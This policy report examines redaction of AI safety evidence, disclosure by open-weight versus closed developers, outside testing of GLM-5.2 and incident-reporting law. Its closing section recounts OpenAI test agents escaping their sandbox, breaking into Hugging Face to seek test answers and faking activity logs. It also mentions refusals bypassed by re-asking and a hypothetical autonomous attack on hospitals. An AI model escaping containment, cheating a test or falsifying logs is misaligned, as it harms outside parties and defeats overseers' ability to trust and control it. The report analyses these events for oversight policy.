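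A redaction on this ground may therefore indicate a risk from the model, or it may only hide a test answer that would be hazardous whichever model was tested. Developers could help by saying whether the redacted material is dangerous by itself or only in combination with the weights. That would reveal little to an attacker but would be useful to someone deciding whether to use the model.

National security justifies a narrower set of secrets. If a government laboratory tests a model with classified questions about nuclear weapons, the developer cannot publish the questions, even if it releases the weights, because the questions and correct answers may reveal what the government knows. The case for hiding the overall result is weaker, because a foreign government can download the model and test it with its own experts. Secrecy would then keep the result from the public but not from a capable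 adversary.

SB 53 lets developers withhold information to protect national security, but only that of the United States. A Chinese developer that fell under the law could not use this ground to withhold information sensitive to its own government. Nor could it cite a Chinese law forbidding publication, since the ground for legal compliance refers to federal and state law.

### What Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment

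The main recent dispute about redaction involves a closed developer. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR began investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

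METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A company whose models help to build better models may have less and less time to find and fix safety problems.

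In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it was free to share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

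An agreement between METR and Anthropic governed the redactions in METR's report, because SB 53's redaction rules apply only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information without showing that the removal was necessary, but it also let METR disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose this, though it is arguably the most useful thing a reader can learn about a redaction.

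On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

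Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, writing that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

### The case for the redactions

Anthropic might not have given METR such access without a right to redact. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see much more than the public does and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted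 them if they were needed to get the report.

There is also a safety argument for this secrecy. If METR is right that AI is speeding up AI research, an account of how Anthropic achieved this could help other companies, including careless ones, do the same. Publishing the evidence could then worsen the problem it documents. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because rivals who learn which approach succeeded can skip the ones that failed.

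The published findings were also unflattering. Anthropic let METR warn the public that its research was accelerating, and even that its own earlier report had been too reassuring. A company that wanted to hide bad news would probably have fought harder over the conclusions.

Evaluators who have read other documents in full have sometimes found nothing troubling in the redacted parts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers, and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, the redactions covered longer extracts from the model's reasoning, wording from a checklist and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

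### The case that secrecy hides weak evidence

A company often has both commercial and safety reasons to keep the same information secret. White's letter gives both, and an outsider cannot tell which one led to the redactions. A developer that feared embarrassment could also justify its redactions in the same words as one that feared helping a reckless rival.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives some grounds for suspicion. METR (2026) reviewed its section on AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it.

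METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that a developer can withhold a lot of evidence even when no redaction is disputed. The February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

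The August 2026 report is a clearer example of how a public version can mislead. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

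Anthropic's wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it left out the uncertainty that readers most needed to know. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

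In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader case against secrecy. Cotra argues that outside scientists have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. This applies with some force to the November assessment, because METR itself thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a reader who could see it might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

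Cotra also points out that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with competitors is difficult. Disclosure is therefore sometimes meant to help other developers. Concern about speeding up rivals may justify hiding a faster training method, but not a better way of monitoring a model. Cotra accepts some redaction to protect intellectual property.

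A redaction is a reason to suspect that a safety report rests on weak evidence, but a redacted report may still be sound. Suppose that 50 of 100 reports rest on weak evidence and 50 on strong evidence. Developers redact important parts of 40 of the weak reports and, to protect real secrets, 20 of the strong ones. Two-thirds of the 60 redacted reports are then weak.

Now suppose an evaluator reads the full versions and approves 90% of the strong reports and 20% of the weak ones. Among the redacted reports it approves, only 31% are weak. If the evaluator is too lenient and approves 60% of the weak ones, that share rises to 57%, and readers learn very little from its approval. Cotra similarly argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods, partly so that others can tell which evaluators are good.

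Anthropic's commercial secrets seem real, and there is little sign that the November redactions hid a weak argument. Readers of that assessment at least know that important evidence is missing. The August report is more troubling because readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" had no reason to suspect that the private version was less certain.

An open-weight developer could not use Anthropic's argument as easily, because publishing the weights already helps rivals, who can build on the model or train their own models on its answers. The developer could still say that disclosing its training methods would help rivals further, but this reason would hardly apply to a safety test that rivals can run themselves.

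### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check only part of METR's assessment. In its public estimate, METR used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks and estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

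Anyone can question those choices, but the data include models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. An outsider who carefully checked METR's conclusion against public information might therefore wrongly reject it.

Open weights let outsiders fill some of the gaps redactions leave. If a developer redacts a capability score, someone else can run a similar test. If it withholds the list of documents it filtered out, a researcher can ask the model about the subject, then fine-tune it and see how quickly the knowledge returns. But these checks come too late to prevent the release.

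Outsiders can learn much less from the weights about the developer's conduct. They cannot tell how long it spent testing, whether it stopped when the results became worrying, whether its experts disagreed, or what it found in tests it chose not to publish. They could learn this only from the company's records, so redactions about testing and decisions deserve more scrutiny in an open release than redactions about the model itself.

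## Do open-weight developers disclose more than closed ones?

Open-weight developers disclose more on average, but mainly about how they built the model. The best-known ones have disclosed less about their models' dangers than the leading closed developers have, and outsiders have had to supply some of the missing information by testing the weights themselves.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies on their disclosures since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no questions and gives a company a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. Thirty-four questions cover what went into building the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, its safeguards and how the company released it. The other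 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

The team scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the team searched public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, so a score partly reflects how willing a company was to take part. Z.ai did not respond and has no score.

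The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The team had replaced 55 of the questions and made others stricter, so some of the fall reflects a harder test. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

Five of the 13 companies in the Index had published the weights of their flagship model. They averaged about 50 points, against about 35 for the eight closed developers. Most of that lead comes from IBM, whose 95 is the highest score in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs, with 66. The three most prominent open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary from the research centre behind the project, lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. The open group's median score is DeepSeek's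 32, below the closed group's median of 37.

Who a company sells to may affect its disclosure more than whether it publishes weights. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, and so does Writer, a closed developer that came second with 72. The four business-focused companies averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the two explanations properly.

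The difference between open and closed developers also depends on the subject. These averages, worked out from the company scores that Wan and colleagues give for each topic, show how:

| Topic | Five open developers | Eight closed developers | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model, such as size and design | 80% | 13% | 75% |
| How the company got its training data | 52% | 18% | 22% |
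| Computing power used | 40% | 17% | 26% |
| Risks, and tests for them | 40% | 28% | 13% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 32% | 40% | 7% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 45% | 10% |

The open developers' large lead in the first row is weak evidence of candour, because anyone who downloads a model can find out its size and much of its design. In the lower rows, the three prominent open developers score well below the closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60% on risks and 80% on safeguards, while Alibaba scored zero on both.

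An open-weight developer can't watch what people do with their copies of a model, but it can pay people who find flaws, tell them how to report one and promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith. The monitoring topic also covers these practices, so comparing open and closed developers on it is less unfair than it might seem.

Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and reported the results at launch. Two were open developers (IBM and AI21 Labs) and two were closed (Anthropic and OpenAI). Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

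The Index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company would earn the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one. It also covers models that are now old, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

### More recent ratings

Newer reviews cover disclosure in less detail. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index covers nine companies, including developers of open and closed models. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven independent experts graded the companies and that Anthropic led in five of the six areas. Companies of both kinds scored very poorly on their plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. The grades cover what companies do as well as what they disclose, so they don't show which kind of developer discloses more about danger.

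Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 documents and assessed four practices, including incident reporting, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI calls progress uneven and warns that companies increasingly share such information only in private.

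Two reviews cover only open models. The review by Paskov and colleagues, described earlier, is more relevant to danger, and it found that most model families met none of the requirements for testing. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious reason to be harsh.

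### What the documents contain

Most people who download a model learn about it from its model card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the documents for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card, 425 had an explicit licence and 376 had safety-specific content. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

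The figure of 376 probably overstates how much developers disclose. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words connected with risks such as cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and bias, a method that doesn't distinguish a careful test from a one-sentence warning. They found that safety sections often gave general disclaimers, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without explaining what the developer had tested, how the model had failed or what kind of attack had made it fail.

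Although more people depend on popular models, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how often safety-related words appeared in model cards. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google used many such words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. Meta's result is a little surprising given its poor score in the Transparency Index, but a company can mention many risks in a card without reporting any test of them.

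Alibaba has a use policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't refer to it. Most Qwen models also come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone broad rights to use and change them, so someone who reads both the card and the licence could reasonably conclude that Alibaba forbids nothing. Chae and colleagues think that a separate policy would often be hard to enforce when the licence grants such broad rights, and add that US courts have been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. Meta avoids part of this problem by writing its restrictions into the Llama licence.

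Chae and colleagues want a standard safety card for each model that would list which other models influenced it, how the developer trained it to refuse requests, and how it behaved under realistic attack. They studied only open-weight models, so their results show how little those models' documents disclose, but not whether closed developers' documents disclose more.

### Results with and without safeguards

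A developer can test a model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards working or with them removed. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should do both and report both results. Either result alone can mislead. For example, a model that could help make a weapon but reliably refuses may be suitable for a hosted service but not for open release. One that tries to help but lacks the knowledge may be safe to release openly, but its weak refusals are a warning about the developer's next, more capable model.

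Bowen and colleagues reviewed the leading companies in early 2025 and found that few reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI was the best example, publishing detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how rarely that version refused, and it gave no results with safeguards on. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards.

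The open-weight developers disclosed less. Meta covered weapons risks from Llama 3.1 in one sentence, reporting no meaningful help to malicious people without explaining whether the safeguards were on. In its cyber tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests. Alibaba published a brief check of how often Qwen2 complied with requests about crime, fraud and similar subjects. The card for DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation.

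Practice has improved unevenly since then. OpenAI published results for gpt-oss both as released and after hostile fine-tuning, and Concordia AI ran its shutdown tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro with and without the provider's guardrails.

Z.ai began disclosing more within a few months. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results for the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Z.ai had also published no safety framework for the model. By November it had published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and a framework, but much less about how well the model's safeguards worked.

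### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai disclosed so little about GLM-5.2's dangers that most of what the public knows about them comes from other people's tests. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics, to check that it had set the model up correctly.

CAISI then tested some of Z.ai's claims, including that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse on this test than even the older Opus 4.6. In hacking, however, CAISI found it about as capable as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

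GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose, even over exchanges of up to 300 messages. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model when it was working as an agent with emails, calendars and documents.

The non-profit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, which cites a TechCrunch report, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that the model refused most malicious requests, but the difference may come from how the testers phrased their tasks. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse more in response to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work. A developer that published only results like CAISI's could make its safeguards look strong, and a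 single outside test like SaferAI's could make them look absent.

SaferAI also could not finish the hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, because it refused so consistently. The refusals are reassuring about the model's safeguards, but they prevent outsiders from measuring its underlying hacking ability. CAISI could measure this ability in some closed models because it used versions with the filters switched off, which the public can't get. Any capable research group can run an open-weight model without filters and without asking the developer.

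In July 2026, the UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts per model at each task. It also ran simulated attacks on whole computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Its simulated networks also lack the human defenders and alarms that a real attacker might face.

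AISI measured how much an attack would cost, which developers seldom include in a safety report. At advertised prices, one long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make dozens of attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although more attempts would not necessarily get a weaker model past a step it can't do. V4-Pro refused some of the short tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

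### How far outside testing replaces disclosure

These tests gave the public a good picture of how GLM-5.2 behaves, and probably a more trustworthy one than Z.ai would have given, but they came late. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published it on 17 July. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model had a month to do so before the report was public. CAISI and Fasano and colleagues also published their assessments of GLM-5.3 only after its weights were out. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 but had to wait for the developer to release the weights.

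Outside testers also concentrate on a few models and a few dangers. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. A somewhat weaker model that millions of people use might never be tested this closely. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, and few groups have private tests as good as a government's.

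Even the best outside tests may understate the danger. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place in all its tests, and AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full capabilities. Neither tried the kind of hostile fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Estimates of the gap between open and closed models in hacking also vary with the method used. AISI put it at four to seven months, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The rough agreement between these estimates is better evidence than either would be alone.

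Training data is much harder to recover by testing. If a developer trains a model on the questions of a public benchmark, deliberately or not, the model will score higher than its ability deserves. None of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about 6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a well-known public test of software engineering, but 36 points behind on CAISI's private programming test. Overlap could produce this pattern, but so could a real weakness at the kind of work in the private test, and only Z.ai has the records that could settle the question.

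Outside tests also can't explain why Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Z.ai may have tested the model's hacking ability beforehand and kept the results private, which would mean it knowingly published a capable hacking model without warning anyone. Or it may never have run the tests, and released the model without knowing how well it could hack. A regulator or customer deciding whether to trust the company's next release would want to know which happened.

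Outside testing works best when the developer has disclosed results to check. CAISI could confirm its setup in science and mathematics against Z.ai's published scores. But it had no such scores for hacking, so it could measure the danger but could not tell whether Z.ai had judged that danger correctly.

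## How does incident reporting work, and where does it fail for modified models?

Incident reporting works only if someone notices harm, someone links it to a model, the news reaches a party with a duty to report it, and that party can act on it. If the model is a modified copy of published weights, people will usually notice serious harm, but they may never learn which model was involved. Even if they do, there may be nobody with a duty to report the harm or the power to stop it.

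### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes about and causes harm.
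- People lose control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Only large frontier developers face this penalty, though smaller ones have the same duty to report.

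New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. Each violation after the first can cost a large developer up to $3 million.

EU law sets a much lower bar for harm than California does. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists deaths, severe harm to physical or mental health, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as examples of serious incidents under the Code. A single death can therefore qualify, whereas California's definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

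| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Main deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | Becoming aware of the incident |

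The shortest EU reporting deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that this deadline applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause.

In all three places, the start of the reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it identifies incidents, but don't prescribe how it must search for them. The EU asks for more, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers who sign the Code must set up processes to track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life. The Code also suggests checking outside sources, such as news and police reports, and giving people who build on a model a way to report problems. An open-weight developer can do both without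 logs.

The AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and some medical devices. The deadline is 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm (Latham & Watkins). A company that substantially modifies such a system counts as its provider and must report incidents itself (DLA Piper, 2025). This could cover a firm that turns downloaded weights into a recruitment product, but it does little about a criminal who runs a private copy and sells nothing.

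### Rules that lose their meaning after release

Reporting unauthorised access to weights makes sense when a developer is trying to keep them secret. Once the developer has published them, everyone has permission to download them, and a permissive licence such as GLM-5.3's also lets everyone modify them. A developer with a stricter licence might argue that modifying the weights in breach of its terms is unauthorised, but SB 53 does not say whether that counts.

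The category for deceiving the developer also hardly applies to a downloaded copy, because the developer has no controls or monitoring there for the model to get around. The remaining categories are loss of control that injures someone and catastrophic harm. If a human hacker supervises a downloaded model while it does $50 million of damage, the incident probably fits neither category.

The rules on weights still matter before a release, and for versions a developer never meant to release. If someone stole a copy that a developer had deliberately trained to be dangerous, governments would want to know at once. The EU Code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 does so only if someone is injured or killed, and by then a warning is much less useful.

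### One attack through two kinds of model

A hypothetical attack shows where reporting fails. A criminal gives an AI agent a list of hospitals and leaves it to work overnight. The agent breaks into a software supplier that the hospitals share and locks the patient records of 30 of them. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and 60 patients die or suffer serious injury. Because the toll exceeds 50 and the agent acts without supervision, the attack seems to meet both California's definition and the EU's. This example assumes that both laws cover the company that trained the original model.

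Suppose first that the criminal used a hosted model. The hospitals notice the attack within minutes, and the developer might have noticed it earlier, because the agent's commands passed through its servers. Investigators find signs of an AI agent and ask the leading developers for help. One of them searches its logs for the supplier's network address and finds the account. It now knows enough to report the incident, which starts the reporting deadlines. It can also close the account, adjust its filters, save the evidence for the police and check whether the same customer attacked anyone else.

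Now suppose the criminal used a derivative of an open-weight model. An anonymous person had downloaded the original, removed its refusals, trained it on attack code and uploaded it under a new name, and the criminal ran it on private machines. The hospitals would notice just as quickly, but no developer would have logs to search. Investigators could see that something had made thousands of decisions at machine speed, but they couldn't tell from that which model it was.

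If the police later seize the machines, they may find the file and work out which model it came from. These laws do not require them to tell the original developer. If the developer hears anyway, it has to decide whether a renamed and retrained copy is still one of "its frontier models" under SB 53, because the law does not specify. The developer can warn people and ask hosting platforms to delete the derivative, but the criminal's copy will keep working.

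| Step | Hosted model | Derivative on private machines | Who has a duty under these laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Hospitals, and perhaps the developer | Hospitals only | EU developers must keep track of incidents; hospitals have no duty |
| Link it to a model | The developer searches its logs | **Breaks here:** investigators may never identify the model | No outsider |
| Tell someone who must report | The developer already knows | **Breaks again:** the modifier usually has no duty, and the original developer may never hear | The original developer, if it learns enough and the derivative counts as its model |
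| Act | The developer closes the account and changes its filters | **Mostly breaks:** the developer can warn people but can't stop the copy | EU developers must take corrective action |

The hospitals may also have to report the attack under cybersecurity or privacy laws. Those reports can help other hospitals defend themselves, but the hospitals don't have to name a model in them.

A stricter duty to report would not help much while investigators cannot trace most attacks to the original model. Suppose there are 100 attacks that use modified models. Victims notice 95, investigators identify the original model in 10, and its developer hears about 4. Even if a law got all 10 identified cases reported, 85 of the attacks that victims noticed would remain untraced.

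### When does a modifier become responsible?

In the EU, a person who modifies a model can become its provider, the AI Act's term for the party with the developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original has systemic risk, the modifier then takes on the duties for such models, including incident reporting. A modifier who can't find out how much computing the original took can use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

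Almost no fine-tuning uses enough compute to make the modifier a provider. When someone retrains a whole model, the compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so a modifier would need to train a model on more than 10 trillion tokens if it was originally trained on 30 trillion. That is about 33,000 times the roughly 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their long attack on filtered models. Removing refusals can take far less compute than that attack, and merging two models may involve no training.

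The test measures effort because effort is easy to count, but a cheap modification can be more dangerous than an expensive one. A company that spends heavily to teach a model Icelandic law might become its provider, while a person who spends $200 making a model help with weapons would not. Still, one reasonable argument for a high threshold is that the same rule has to cover students and hobbyists who adapt models harmlessly, few of whom could carry out a systemic-risk assessment. Another is that a lower threshold would do nothing about anonymous modifiers.

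The American laws seem to leave out modifiers too. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it uses a tiny fraction of the 10²⁶ operations that bring a developer under SB 53. SB 53 adds fine-tuning to the computing total when "the developer applies" it to an earlier model, which leaves a little room to argue that the modifier inherits the whole total. New York uses the same wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the New York law also leaves out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers. A distilled copy could have many of the original's abilities without anyone having to report what people do with it.

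RAISE also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. That is fair when a stranger has altered the developer's model, but if the stranger is anonymous, the authority may have no one to hold responsible.

### What if the developer is abroad?

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the company that must report an incident will often be outside the country where the harm happens. The AI Act covers foreign developers who put models on the EU market, which can include publishing weights for download there. It also requires foreign developers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators a contact if the developer complies.

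New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. On its face, that could include a Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan. California's law has no such clause, according to MultiState. Either state could struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no office or assets in the United States. A foreign developer that sells a hosted service to Americans has more to lose by ignoring the rules than one that only publishes model weights.

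Anonymous modifiers are a harder problem, because an authority can't ask another government for help until it knows which government to ask. The modifier, the criminal and the hosting platform may also be in three different countries. Even if the original developer cooperated, it could tell investigators only what it knows about its own release.

### What OpenAI's records made possible

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, by contrast, the models involved were under a developer's control. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

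Hugging Face noticed the attack without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion and how the company reported it to the police. Although Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, it could not tell which model was behind them, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight. If an AI company with a full log can't identify the model used to attack it, a hospital is unlikely to do better.

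OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the breach at Hugging Face to an OpenAI test by comparing their records. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its tests. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI did not realise that its test was connected to the breach until the companies exchanged information about the credentials, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. It disclosed its role on 21 July.

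OpenAI could then reconstruct much of what had happened from its records, which showed that the agents had run code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. The records also showed which model had done most of the work. In updates to its original disclosure, OpenAI wrote that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It said it would notify the owners of such services, some of whom might never have found out on their own.

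OpenAI could also stop the models. It reported shutting down all work with the internal model's family by 23 July, and it locked away the weights. If a stranger had run the same attack with downloaded weights, Hugging Face could still have fixed the vulnerabilities in its systems. But it would have had no second set of records to compare, and nobody could have switched the model off.

When hosted models blocked its requests, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 helped the company do in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, with no outside monitoring, so none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials had to leave its systems. A criminal with a private copy would be protected by the same lack of monitoring. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

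### The law did not require a report

OpenAI did not have to report the breach to California. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Of the incidents SB 53 covers, the closest match is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes only evaluations designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk,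 and people could easily disagree about whether it did.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lowering the threshold would help with incidents like this one, where the developer has evidence but no duty to share it. It would help much less with derivatives, because the developer has no evidence to report.

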